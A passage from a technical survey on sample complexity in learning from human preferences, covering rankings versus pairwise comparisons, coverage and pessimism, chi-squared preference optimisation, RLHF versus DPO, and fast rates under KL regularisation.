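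Fisher information is a more useful measure than bits for learning rewards, because it determines the error of the best estimate in large samples, while bits measure how unpredictable a ranking is. Under the Plackett-Luce model, when all K responses are equally good, a full ranking carries exactly as much Fisher information as 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) independent comparisons among the same responses, and a top choice carries as much as 2(K − 1)/K. If the learner splits the ranking into all its pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model as though they were independent, the ranking is equivalent to 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) independent comparisons.

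| Responses | Implied pairs | Worth of the full ranking | Worth after splitting into pairs | Worth of the top choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.81 | 7.88 | 1.71 |

Ranking four responses is a good use of an annotator's time if it takes less than about 3.8 times as long as a single comparison. The value of a ranking grows roughly in proportion to K, the number of responses ranked, while the number of pairs it implies grows as K². Choosing only the best response is never worth more than two comparisons, however many responses the annotator reads.

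### Splitting a ranking into pairs

InstructGPT's developers used the split version. Zhu and colleagues prove that both versions converge to the true weights and that the full likelihood has the smaller error in large samples. Judging by the table, the loss from splitting seems modest for rankings of the length used in practice, at about 6% for four equally good responses and 11% for seven. Splitting has a larger effect on the error bars, because a developer who treats the six pairs from a ranking of four as independent will think the estimate is more precise than it is.

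Splitting works here because the learner keeps every pair. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warn that naive splitting can lead to the wrong answer even with unlimited data, and correct for this by weighting the pairs unequally. Suppose people see A, B and C from the earlier example but mark only the worst one, and the developer records that each of the other two beat it. Among the records that pair A with B, A wins 82% of the time, although the true probability is 73%. The error arises because the outcome of the ranking determines which pairs are recorded.

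Neither version has clearly done better in experiments. Lee and colleagues got better results from splitting rankings into pairs in simulations with five features. They attribute this to the approximations needed to choose which responses to show under the full likelihood. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model rank three to five images of a simulated robot's progress, and trained rewards on the rankings both ways. One of the two had the highest average success rate among the preference-based methods in two of three tasks, but neither was consistently better than the other. For language models, *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng) extends DPO to learn from a choice among several responses or from a ranking of the best few.

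### Bounds for rankings

The early bounds showed no benefit from longer rankings. For top choices among K items, Shah and colleagues found the same d/n rate as for pairs, with K affecting only the constants. For full rankings, Zhu and colleagues bound the squared error by order K⁴d/(γ²n), with an even smaller constant γ = e^(−4LB), so their bound is worse for ranking seven responses than for comparing two. They say the dependence on K is probably loose. Their bound for rankings split into pairs has no K⁴ factor, but it doesn't improve with K either. Both groups treat K as a small constant, citing advice from psychology that people should not compare more than about seven options.

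Lee and colleagues proved the first bound on a policy's suboptimality gap that improves with K, the number of responses in each ranking. When the learner chooses which responses people rank, the gap after n rankings is at most of order d/√(Kn), up to logarithms and a lower-order term. The bound contains d instead of √d because the learner starts without data and has to explore all d directions. Their lower bound is d/(K√n), which is smaller by a factor of √K. For a target gap g, the number of rankings needed is therefore between d²/(K²g²) and d²/(Kg²), and going from pairs to rankings of six cuts the upper bound to a third.

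The true dependence on K is probably closer to 1/K than to 1/K². A ranking consists of K − 1 choices, and each choice supplies a limited amount of information, so the total can't grow faster than linearly in K. Lee and colleagues found that the gap shrank as K rose from 2 to 7 on two sets of real questions and answers, but a reward model generated the rankings according to the Plackett-Luce model. Human annotators may rank seven long answers more carelessly than two, which would reduce the benefit of longer rankings.

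### When the Bradley-Terry model is false

All these results assume that some reward explains people's choices. Pukdee and colleagues study when a dataset meets this assumption. If the preferred response in each record comes from one distribution p₊ and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋, the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with reward log(p₊(a | x)/p₋(a | x)). Conversely, any choices that fit the model could have arisen this way. If someone writes each preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two responses are not independent, and the model may be wrong.

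A good fit doesn't prove that the reward measures quality. If a developer draws all the preferred responses from a strong model and, independently, all the rejected ones from a weak model, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. The reward it learns is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, which reflects any stylistic differences between them.

When no reward fits the preferences exactly, maximum likelihood finds the reward whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic preferences among 16 items. They altered the preferences so that no reward could explain them, but kept the closest reward the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward's typical error, measured against the closest reward, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in predicted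 win probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 with unaltered preferences.

The learned reward also depends on which pairs people compared, because the average runs over the pairs in the data. In the earlier cycle, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, the fitted scores are equal only when all three pairs are equally common. If nobody compared C with A, the fitted model ranks A first and C last, and predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, although people choose C over A 60% of the time. If the missing pair is A and B, B ranks first, and if it is B and C, C ranks first. The Bradley-Terry model fits each of these three datasets perfectly.

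Another approach drops the single score and defines the best response by its win rates. The algorithms in *Learning from Human Feedback*, a UCLA dissertation, look for one of two kinds of winner. The Borda winner is the response with the highest average probability of beating the others. The von Neumann winner is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the cycle, all three responses tie for Borda winner, and the von Neumann winner gives each response a third of the time.

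## From reward error to policy loss

A reward estimate can be accurate on average over the responses in the data and still lead to a bad policy, because the new policy may mostly produce other responses. This problem is easiest to see with a fixed dataset and the objective J, which is expected reward without a penalty.

### A rare response that wins by luck

Suppose a prompt has a good response A with reward 1 and two poor responses, B and Q, with reward 0. The reference policy generates A and B almost half the time each, and Q once in 10,000 responses. The only constraint on the estimated rewards is that they lie between 0 and 3. In 10,000 comparisons, Q appears about twice. If Q wins both times, raising its estimated reward always makes the data more probable, so maximum likelihood gives it a reward of 3, the highest allowed.

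This mistake adds only 3²/10,000 = 0.0009 to the mean squared error over the reference policy's responses, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of 0.03. But the policy that maximises the estimated reward always produces Q, so its suboptimality gap is 1, the largest possible in this example.

Luck of this kind is common when there are many rare responses. Q beats A 27% of the time and B half the time, so it has about a 16% chance of appearing at least once and winning every comparison. With twenty responses like Q, the chance that at least one does so is 97%. The learner picks the response with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one it has overestimated. This is one cause of overoptimisation, in which a policy's true quality falls while its score under the learned reward keeps rising.

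### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the data cover a policy π by

C(π) = E[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)], with x from the prompt distribution and a from π.

A smaller C means better coverage. The reference policy has C = 1. In the example, C is about 2 for the policy that always writes A and 10,000 for the policy that always writes Q.

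For a language model, a policy that always gives one particular long answer has a very large C, because the reference policy almost never produces that exact answer. C can be much smaller for a policy that spreads its probability over many responses. If the policy samples from the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, in the same proportions as the reference policy, then C = 100.

Let s be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward over the reference policy's responses, with the arbitrary shift in rewards fixed. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error over the responses of any other policy π is at most s√C(π). For Q, this bound is 0.03 × √10,000 = 3, which equals the error in its estimated reward.

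Now let π* be a comparison policy and π̂ the policy with the highest estimated reward. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* under the estimate, it can be worse in truth only if the estimate is too low for π* or too high for π̂. Therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ s√C(π*) + s√C(π̂).

The first term depends on single-policy coverage, the coverage of the policy the learner is meant to match. The second depends on the policy the learner chooses. This could be any policy in the class, so a guarantee made in advance must use the largest C(π) in the class, known as all-policy coverage. Here that is 10,000, even though an optimal policy has a coverage of 2.

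### Pessimism, step by step

Pessimism removes the second term. The learner proceeds as follows.

1. It estimates the reward by maximum likelihood.
2. It forms a confidence set containing every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the estimate. The set is large enough to contain the true reward with high probability.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that the policy has under any reward in the set. It measures this value relative to a fixed baseline, since comparisons reveal only differences in reward.
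4. It chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest.

In the example, B is the baseline. About 5,000 comparisons pair A with B, so A's estimated lead over B has a standard error of about 0.03, and even a cautious lower bound on that lead is about 0.9. Q has won two comparisons, but a response with reward 0 would win both between 7% and 25% of the time, depending on its opponents. The learner can't rule out a reward of 0 for Q, so it chooses A.

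To see why this works in general, write L(π) for the lowest value from step 3, with J measured from the same baseline. If the true reward is in the confidence set, L(π̂) is at most J(π̂), and step 4 ensures that L(π̂) is at least L(π*). Hence

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π*).

The right-hand side contains only the uncertainty about π*, so the bound no longer depends on the coverage of the learned policy. For a class of N candidate rewards, it is of order √(C(π*) log N/n), leaving out factors that depend on the range of rewards. Taking π* to be the reference policy shows that the learned policy can't be much worse than the model before tuning.

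Zhu and colleagues introduced a version for linear rewards. Let v be a policy's average feature vector minus that of the baseline, and let w be the radius of the confidence set in the covariance norm. The lowest value is then

θ̂ · v − w√(vᵀΣ_D⁻¹v).

The square root replaces √C(π) and can be far smaller. A response that never occurs in the data may still be well covered if its features resemble those of common responses.

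Pessimism also rejects rare responses that are excellent. Even if Q had a true reward of 3, the learner would not choose it on the basis of two wins. No method can avoid this with a fixed dataset, because the same two wins are also consistent with a poor response.

The harder problem is computation, because step 3 requires searching over reward functions for every policy the learner considers, which is impractical for a language model. Several groups instead added an imitation term to DPO that rewards the policy for reproducing responses from the reference policy. The guarantees for this method require the policy class to satisfy a convexity condition that language models don't meet, and Huang and colleagues show that the method can fail when the condition doesn't hold.

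### Chi-squared preference optimisation

A penalty can also produce pessimism if it grows with the uncertainty. The chi-squared divergence does so, because its average over prompts is

½E[(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x) − 1)²] = (C(π) − 1)/2, with a from π_ref.

A learner that subtracts the chi-squared penalty therefore penalises poor coverage directly. The KL divergence is weaker because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight 1/η can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(ηR), compared with about 1 + ηR under the chi-squared penalty. For ηR = 10, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

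Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), the method that Huang and colleagues propose, builds this penalty into DPO. With z = π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x), DPO represents the reward as (1/η) log z plus a term that depends only on the prompt. χPO represents it as

r(x, a) = (1/η)(z + log z) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The prompt term cancels between two responses, as before, so the learner can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The log z term comes from a KL penalty that χPO keeps alongside the chi-squared penalty. Without the KL penalty, the best policy might give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward would fail. The KL penalty's weight can be very small without changing the guarantee. χPO also clips the implied reward differences at 2R.

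In the example with Q, suppose both methods start from the same faulty estimates of 1 for A, 0 for B and 3 for Q. The formulas for the two optimal policies give these probabilities:

| η | KL penalty: A | KL penalty: Q | Chi-squared and KL: A | Chi-squared and KL: Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 7% | 84% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 18% | 81% | 96% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The combined penalty is slightly too cautious at η = 3, but it lets the learner use a much larger η safely. With the best η for each, the gap is about 0.10 under the KL penalty and 0.002 under the combined one.

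Huang and colleagues give a similar example in which the reference policy writes a safe response half the time, a poor response nearly half the time, and each of two rare responses, one excellent and one terrible, with probability 1/(2n). With a probability of about 14%, neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner may guess wrongly which is which. If it does, the policy trained with DPO at η = 2 ln n writes the terrible response about as often as the safe one. A smaller η reduces this mistake but keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, so it writes the poor response more often. In a more elaborate version of the example, DPO fails at every η.

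### The bound for χPO

The guarantee follows from the earlier inequality with the penalty added. Leaving out the small KL part, χPO maximises estimated reward minus C(π)/(2η). Its policy π̂ scores at least as well on this objective as π*, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ s√C(π*) + C(π*)/(2η) + [s√C(π̂) − C(π̂)/(2η)].

The bracket can't exceed ηs²/2, whatever the coverage of π̂, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the error. For N candidate policies, s² is of order log N/n, again leaving out the range of rewards. Choosing η = √C(π*)/s then gives a gap of order

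√(C(π*) log N/n).

This choice of η requires knowing the coverage of the comparison policy, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to find the best value from the data. Setting η = 1/s avoids this requirement, but the bound becomes C(π*)√(log N/n). For a policy with a coverage of 100, the sample size that guarantees a given loss is 100 times as large under this bound as under the previous one, ignoring constants.

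The full theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy for the penalised objective, and its bound has a factor of order R e^(2R). The exponential comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid, as in the bounds for reward estimation. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared error in the predicted win probability and keeps the 1/√n rate with single-policy coverage. The squared error is bounded, so a false label can do less damage.

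All of these guarantees rely on the assumption that people's choices come from a reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no method has a guarantee based on single-policy coverage alone when preferences can form cycles and the goal is the von Neumann winner. The learner would also need data on the opponents. They give an iterative version of χPO for this problem, but it requires a stronger coverage condition.

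### Which factors no method can avoid

The hypercube argument for the √(d/n) gap extends to coverage. Suppose that the reference policy writes one of each prompt's two responses with probability only 1/C. A record helps to show which response is better only if it pairs the two, which happens at most a fraction 2/C of the time. Each sign therefore has at most 2n/(Cd) useful labels, compared with n/d when every record pairs the two. Putting this number into the two-response bound gives an expected gap of at least about

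0.09√(Cd/n)

on some combination of signs, once n is larger than a multiple of Cd. The best policy in this construction has a coverage of at most C.

A class of 2^d candidates can represent every combination of signs, so d is the base-2 logarithm of the class size. The lower bound therefore matches the tuned χPO bound in its dependence on n, the logarithm of the class size and the coverage of the comparison policy. The constants differ, and the lower bound has neither the χPO bound's factor of e^(2R) nor the additional √C that χPO incurs when η is set without knowing the coverage.

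### When no candidate reward is correct

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues proved a lower bound in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that also covers reward classes that don't contain the true reward. Let b be the root-mean-square error of the best reward in the class, measured over the reference policy's responses. The learner sees n numerical rewards between 0 and R. When b is small enough relative to R/√C and n is at least C log₂ N, every method has an expected gap of at least

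(1/48)[b√C + R√(C log₂ N/n)]

on some problem where the best policy's coverage is at most C. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not.

Their construction divides the prompts into two groups. The first group works like the hypercube above. In the second, every reward in the class gives the two responses equal values, although one is better. The error affects only a response that the reference policy generates with probability 1/C, so an average error of b corresponds to an error of about b√(2C) on that response. A policy that picks the worse response loses that much reward. The number of prompts in the second group grows with n, so each prompt occurs too rarely for any method to learn which of its responses is better.

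For rewards between 0 and 1, a typical error of 0.02 and a coverage of 25 give b√C = 0.1. With the constants in the proof, the guaranteed loss is about 0.018, however large n is. When the number of responses per prompt is bounded, an upper bound for pessimistic learning from numerical rewards has the same two terms, up to constants.

The theorem doesn't cover comparisons, but using them doesn't obviously avoid the loss. Comparing two responses cancels an error that depends only on the prompt, but the error in this construction differs between responses. A developer can avoid the √C amplification by controlling the largest error instead of the average one. In the construction, the largest error is b√(2C), so the unavoidable loss is no greater than that error.

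The bound also doesn't show that a fixed problem stays hard as the data grows. If the set of prompts is fixed and every response occurs in the data, a learner that isn't restricted to the reward class can eventually find the best response to each prompt.

### RLHF compared with DPO

RLHF and DPO both use a KL penalty, but they respond differently when a developer weakens it. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) compared them in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, for linear rewards with d weights and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P weights, up to normalisation. They assumed exact optimisation and measured the gap in plain reward J. Their results below omit logarithms and coverage factors.

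| Method | Statistical error | Effect of a larger η on this error | Added error if no linear reward is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | √(d/n) | None | A constant |
| DPO | ηd_P/n | Grows in proportion | Can shrink as n grows |

Both methods are also biased, because they optimise the penalised objective while the gap is defined by the reward without the penalty. The bias is at most (1/η) times the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. A very large η can remove it in RLHF, but not in DPO, where the statistical error grows with η. The best η for DPO is of order √(n/d_P). Both the bias and the statistical error are then of order √(d_P/n), provided that the KL divergence is bounded.

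The two methods then differ mainly in which dimension their statistical error depends on. If d = d_P = 4,096 and n is a million, both errors are about 0.064, ignoring constants. If a simple reward leads to a complicated policy, d is smaller than d_P and RLHF has the advantage. Nika and colleagues expect this more often in tasks with many steps than in tasks that end after one response.

For a fixed η and large n, DPO's error of ηd_P/n is smaller than √(d/n), but this doesn't show that skipping the reward model saves data. Methods that fit a reward can also reach a 1/n rate when the goal includes the KL penalty, and when the goal is plain reward, the bias from a fixed η remains as n grows. Nika and colleagues also conclude that RLHF does better when n is below the dimension, which they say is usual for language models. In that range, both expressions exceed 1 (the largest possible gap in their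 setting) unless η is small, so the bounds are a weak basis for choosing between the methods.

The coverage factor for RLHF depends on the direction that the data cover worst, so the bound doesn't protect against a response like Q. Removing the penalty from RLHF is safe only when the data cover all directions well. Huang and colleagues show that RLHF with a chi-squared penalty also has a guarantee based on single-policy coverage, so pessimism can be used with or without a separate reward model.

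The last column of the table is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that DPO does better when only the reward class is too small. It also fits the lower bound for incorrect rewards, where the learner has no class that contains the answer.

Reward learning does better than DPO on their sparse task, in which only k of the d reward weights matter, because DPO loses this sparsity when it expresses the reward through a policy. Reward learning achieves an error of k log(d)/n with an estimator that limits the number of non-zero weights, but this estimator is generally hard to compute. The usual practical substitute penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and has a weaker guarantee of √(k log(d)/n). For d = 4,096, k = 10 and 100,000 comparisons, the two guarantees are 0.0008 and 0.029, and DPO's lower bound is 0.041, ignoring constants. Beyond about 200,000 comparisons, the practical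 method's guarantee is no longer below DPO's lower bound, so only the harder estimator has a proven advantage.

Shi and colleagues also studied the case where the reward and policy classes are both too small but match one to one. With unlimited data, RLHF and DPO reach the same value, and a version of DPO that keeps collecting comparisons as the policy changes can do better than both. If only the policy class is too small, DPO may still do worse than RLHF even if it collects new comparisons.

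### When the best response leads by a fixed margin

The 1/√n rate describes the hardest problem at each sample size. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) instead fixes the problem and lets n grow. It assumes bounded linear rewards, a finite set of prompts and responses, and a single best response to each prompt. Its method is RL-LOW (reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights).

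RL-LOW first converts each observed win rate into log-odds, which estimate a reward difference under the Bradley-Terry model. For example, if A beats B in 60% of their comparisons, the estimated difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The method clips extreme win rates so that two wins out of two don't produce an infinite estimate.

To estimate the difference between any two responses, it then combines these log-odds with weights u. The weights must reproduce the difference between the two feature vectors from the feature differences that people actually compared. Among all such weights, RL-LOW picks those that minimise

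V = Σ u²/(share of the comparisons spent on that pair).

V/n is a proxy for the variance of the estimate. If people compare two responses directly in every record, then V = 1. If they compare each of the two only with a third response, each in half the records, then V = 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4, the same factor of 4 that indirect comparison introduced in reward estimation. If no combination of the compared pairs reproduces the difference in reward between the two responses, V is infinite. Chen and Tan prove that in this case no method can make the gap vanish on every problem consistent with the data.

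RL-LOW chooses the response that has a non-negative estimated lead over every alternative. It picks a wrong response only if the estimation error exceeds Δ, the true lead of the best response over that one. The probability of such an error falls roughly as exp(−nΔ²/V), with constants in the exponent. The slowest of these probabilities determines the rate, so the hardness of the problem is

H = the largest V/Δ² over all prompts and all wrong responses.

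The expected gap of RL-LOW falls as exp(−n/H), again up to constants in the exponent. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound of this form for every method, so the exponents match up to a constant factor.

In the earlier example of two responses with a win rate of 55%, Δ is about 0.2 and V is 1, so H is about 25. Hoeffding's bound for the majority vote, e^(−0.005n), is the same as exp(−n/(8H)). For a problem with a fixed Δ, the expected gap is therefore at most about Δexp(−nΔ²/8), which can be compared with the largest value of this expression over all Δ:

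| Comparisons | Δ = 0.2 | Δ = 0.02 | Largest over all Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0013 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻²³ | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The last column shows the majority vote's worst case, about 1.2/√n. This is consistent with the exponential rate because the hardest Δ shrinks as n grows. RL-LOW has a worst-case gap of order 1/√n, slightly better than the √(log n/n) that follows from the bound of Zhu and colleagues. Its private version has the same H when n is large.

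H depends on the coverage of every wrong response because RL-LOW isn't pessimistic. In the example with Q, if each response has its own reward, V for the comparison between A and Q is about 5,000, and so is H. With the same constant of 8, the exponential factor after 10,000 comparisons is still e^(−0.25) = 0.78. A method that uses its estimates without pessimism will eventually stop choosing Q, but only with a much larger dataset.

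H can also make a problem look harder than it is. If the two best responses differ in reward by 0.001, H is at least a million, although choosing the second-best response loses only 0.001 in reward. Prompts often have many nearly equivalent answers, so a language model's policy may become good long before the exponential rate applies.

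## Why a KL penalty lowers the number of comparisons

When the learner maximises reward alone, a tiny error in the estimated rewards can make it switch entirely to a worse response. Under the KL-regularised objective V_η, the best policy divides its probability among several responses, and a tiny error changes those probabilities only slightly. The loss then grows with the square of the reward error.

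### The gap as a KL divergence

Substituting DPO's expression for the reward, (1/η) log(π_η/π_ref) + (1/η) log Z, into V_η(π), for any policy π, makes the reference policy cancel:

V_η(π) = (1/η) E[log Z(x)] − (1/η) E[KL(π ‖ π_η)].

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero only when π equals the optimal policy π_η, so the first term is the highest possible value, and

gap of π = (1/η) E[KL(π ‖ π_η)].

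This identity is exact no matter how the learner arrived at π. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses a version for multi-step tasks, where the divergence compares whole sequences of actions.

Now suppose the learner fits a reward r̂ with error e = r̂ − r and uses the Gibbs policy π̂ for r̂. This policy is proportional to π_η exp(ηe), so the error tilts the optimal policy towards overestimated responses. For a small tilt, the KL divergence is about half the variance of ηe, which gives

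gap ≈ (η/2) E[Var(e)],

where the variance is over the optimal policy's responses to a single prompt. There is no term proportional to e itself, because V_η is flat at its maximum. If the errors on each prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1 and η = 1, the gap is about 0.005, and halving the errors reduces it to about 0.00125. Liu also proves a firm bound: if the errors on a prompt differ by at most 1/η, the gap is at most 0.72η times the variance of e over the learned policy's responses.

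An error that depends only on the prompt does not change the variance, and comparisons cannot identify that part of the reward. For a linear reward, the mean squared error in reward differences is of order d/n, so with good coverage the gap is of order ηd/n. For N candidate rewards, the gap is of order η log N/n.

Zhao and colleagues explained in 2024 that earlier analyses missed this rate because they bounded the loss by the sum of the reward errors under the optimal and learned policies, as in the argument for plain reward. The penalty terms cancel in that argument, so it doesn't use the flatness of the objective at its maximum.

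### Two responses and two regimes

Suppose the reference policy writes each of two responses half the time, and their rewards differ by 0.2. The optimal policy writes the better one with probability σ(0.2η). A learner that stays at the reference policy has a gap of

(1/η) log cosh(0.1η), where cosh(v) = (e^v + e^(−v))/2.

If a learner estimates the difference as −0.2, its policy favours the worse response as strongly as the optimal policy favours the better one. The two policies incur the same KL penalty, so the gap is the difference in their expected rewards.

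| Penalty | How often the optimal policy writes the better response | Gap of the reference policy | Gap after learning the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 55% | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| η = 10 | 88% | 0.043 | 0.152 |
| η = 100 | almost 100% | 0.093 | 0.200 |
| None | 100% | 0.100 | 0.200 |

The function log cosh(v) is close to v²/2 when v is small and to v − ln 2 when v is large. For a reward difference t, staying at the reference policy therefore loses about ηt²/8 when the penalty is strong (small ηt) and about t/2 when it is weak (large ηt), which is nearly the same as for plain reward.

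The same function appears in the lower bound. Liu considers two problems, one in which the first response is better by t and one in which the second is. For any policy, the gaps on the two problems add up to at least (2/η) log cosh(ηt/2), and the reference policy attains this minimum. A learner can do better only if the data help it tell the problems apart. In the earlier two-response argument, the total KL divergence over n labels was about 1 when t was about 1.4/√n. Using the same t and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality here shows that every method has an expected gap of at least about

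(0.18/η) log cosh(0.7η/√n)

on one of the two problems. This is about 0.046η/n when n is much larger than η², and 0.13/√n when n is much smaller. The second expression is the earlier lower bound for plain reward. In the fast regime, maximum likelihood has a gap of about 0.5η/n when the two rewards are nearly equal, so the rates match and the constants differ by a factor of about 11.

With d equally common prompts of this kind, each prompt gets about n/d labels, and the switch occurs when n is of order η²d. For d = 4,096, that is about 4,100 comparisons if η = 1 and 41 million if η = 100. The gap at the switch is of order 1/η, so the penalty reduces the number of comparisons only for target gaps below 1/η. At η = 100, it reduces the number about tenfold for a target gap of 0.001 but not at all for a target gap of 0.1.

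### Which responses the data must cover

The approximation for the gap uses errors on the optimal policy's responses, but the data come from the reference policy. Zhao and colleagues proved the exact bound in 2024. It is η times the mean squared error over the responses of a third policy, which lies between the optimal policy and the learned one. This third policy is unknown, so the learner cannot check how well the data cover it.

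To solve this, they assumed strong coverage and collected data in two rounds. D² is the largest possible ratio of the squared difference between two candidate rewards on a single response to its average over the reference policy's responses. The first round uses about η²D² log N comparisons to make every reward estimate accurate to within 1/η. The partly tuned policy then gives each response a probability within a constant factor of what the unknown policy gives it. Its own responses are therefore suitable data for the second round, which takes about η log N/g comparisons. Because D² affects only the first round, coverage adds to the total instead of multiplying it. If rewards range up to B, learning from comparisons multiplies the size of both rounds by e^B.

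The first round can require a very large number of comparisons. For a linear reward, D² is at least d even with an ideal reference policy, and log N is about d. With d = 4,096 and η = 1, the first round takes about 17 million comparisons, ignoring constants. It needs more comparisons than the second round unless the target gap is below 1/4,096.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reaches the 1/g rate from a fixed dataset by adding pessimism, and needs coverage only of the optimal policy. Its learner lowers each estimated reward by its uncertainty before applying the Gibbs formula, so with high probability it underestimates every reward. As these errors are gradually phased in, the policy moves from the optimal one to the learned one, and probability shifts away from the most underestimated responses,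 which also have the largest squared errors. The mean squared error is therefore highest under the optimal policy, so the unknown policy in between cannot make the bound worse.

They also proved that a coverage factor is unavoidable. When g is small, every method needs at least order ηC log N/g comparisons on some problem, where C is the largest value of π_η(a | x)/π_ref(a | x) instead of an average. The upper bound measures coverage through the reward class, and the two measures can differ greatly. For example, if a rare response's features are the sum of those of two common responses, the learner can predict its reward from theirs even when C is large.

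For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty limits C to e^η, so a learner doesn't need pessimism when the penalty is strong. Ji and colleagues list an earlier result of this kind for comparisons, with a gap of order ηe^η log N/n. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) find a similar trade-off in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, with a factor of e^(2η), for learners that collect data as they learn.

Other penalties can also produce the fast rate. Zhao and colleagues showed in the 2025 paper that order η log N/g comparisons are enough with a chi-squared penalty in the objective, with no coverage factor. The bound for χPO does have a coverage factor, but that bound is on plain reward. When the chi-squared penalty is part of the objective, the optimal policy itself stays close to the reference policy. In their simulations of two-response problems with numerical rewards, the gap fell roughly as 1/n under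 both penalties, but it depended on coverage only under the KL penalty.

Reversing the KL divergence makes it average over the reference policy's responses, so it penalizes a policy for giving those responses too little probability. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proved a 1/g rate for this penalty too, and found that the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

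### Nearly matching bounds in both regimes

In May 2026, Ji and colleagues came close to settling the case where each of S prompts has A possible responses and every response has its own reward. Up to logarithms, the best achievable gap from n numerical rewards is

- ηSAC/n when n is above about η²SAC, and
- √(SAC/n) when n is below it.

The slow and fast rates give the same gap when it equals 1/η. With 100 prompts, 10 responses each, C = 5 and η = 10, the fast rate takes over at about 500,000 rewards, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 5 million rewards, the fast rate gives a gap of about 0.01 and the slow rate gives 0.03. A pessimistic learner attains both rates. In the fast regime, the general bound from 2025 would give this learner a gap SA times larger, so bounds for general reward classes may be larger partly because of how they are proved.

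The lower bound uses a different kind of hard problem in each regime. With a strong penalty, the optimal policy gives substantial probability to many responses, so the learner must estimate many rewards accurately. With a weak penalty, the hard problems have several responses tied for best. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, a third of the responses are equally good, and the rest are slightly worse. A policy that always gives the same good response has C = A. The KL-regularised optimum spreads its probability over all the good responses, so its C is only about 3, but the learner still has to work out which responses are good. Earlier constructions had a single best response, and their lower bounds missed a factor of √A.

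The constants in this proof are large. The slow-regime bound applies when n lies between 10SAC log A and η²SAC/(3456 log A), and this range is empty unless η exceeds about 186 log A, which is about 200 for three responses per prompt.

Liu extended the two regimes to multi-step problems in November 2026. The learner knows the rewards but not where each action leads, and it can sample the outcome of any action in any situation. With K combinations of situation and action and an effective length of H steps, the number of samples needed is of order

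KH³/(g · max(g, 1/η)),

up to logarithms, and no method can do better when g is not too large. The switch is again at g = 1/η. The factor H³ is the same as without a penalty, whereas earlier guarantees at the fast rate had H⁵. In simulations of a two-action task with H = 40, the worst-case gap followed the predicted change from 1/√n to 1/n, staying within a factor of 3.6 of the formula from 100 to 30 million samples per action.

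The table gives the sample sizes for small g, omitting logarithms in g and factors that depend on the range of rewards. D*² is the ratio used to define D², averaged over the optimal policy's responses.

| Work | What the learner observes | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Numerical rewards or comparisons, in two rounds | (η²D² + η/g) log N | (η/g) log N |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Numerical rewards or comparisons, fixed dataset | (ηD*²/g) log N | (ηC/g) log N |
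| Ji and colleagues, 2026 | Numerical rewards, fixed dataset | ηSAC/g | ηSAC/g |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 (reversed KL) | Numerical rewards, fixed dataset | ηC²SA/g | ηSA/g |
| Liu, 2026 | Outcomes of actions, with known rewards | ηKH³/g | ηKH³/g |

Only the first two rows cover human comparisons. The sharpest results, whose upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors, are for learners that receive numerical rewards or are given the reward function in advance.

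### Does the fast rate carry over to true reward?

The number of comparisons falls partly because the measure of success is easier to satisfy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the untuned reference policy has a gap of at most η/8, which is the one-step version of a bound Liu proves. With η = 1, the reference policy therefore meets a target of 0.125 without any comparisons, even if most of its responses are poor.

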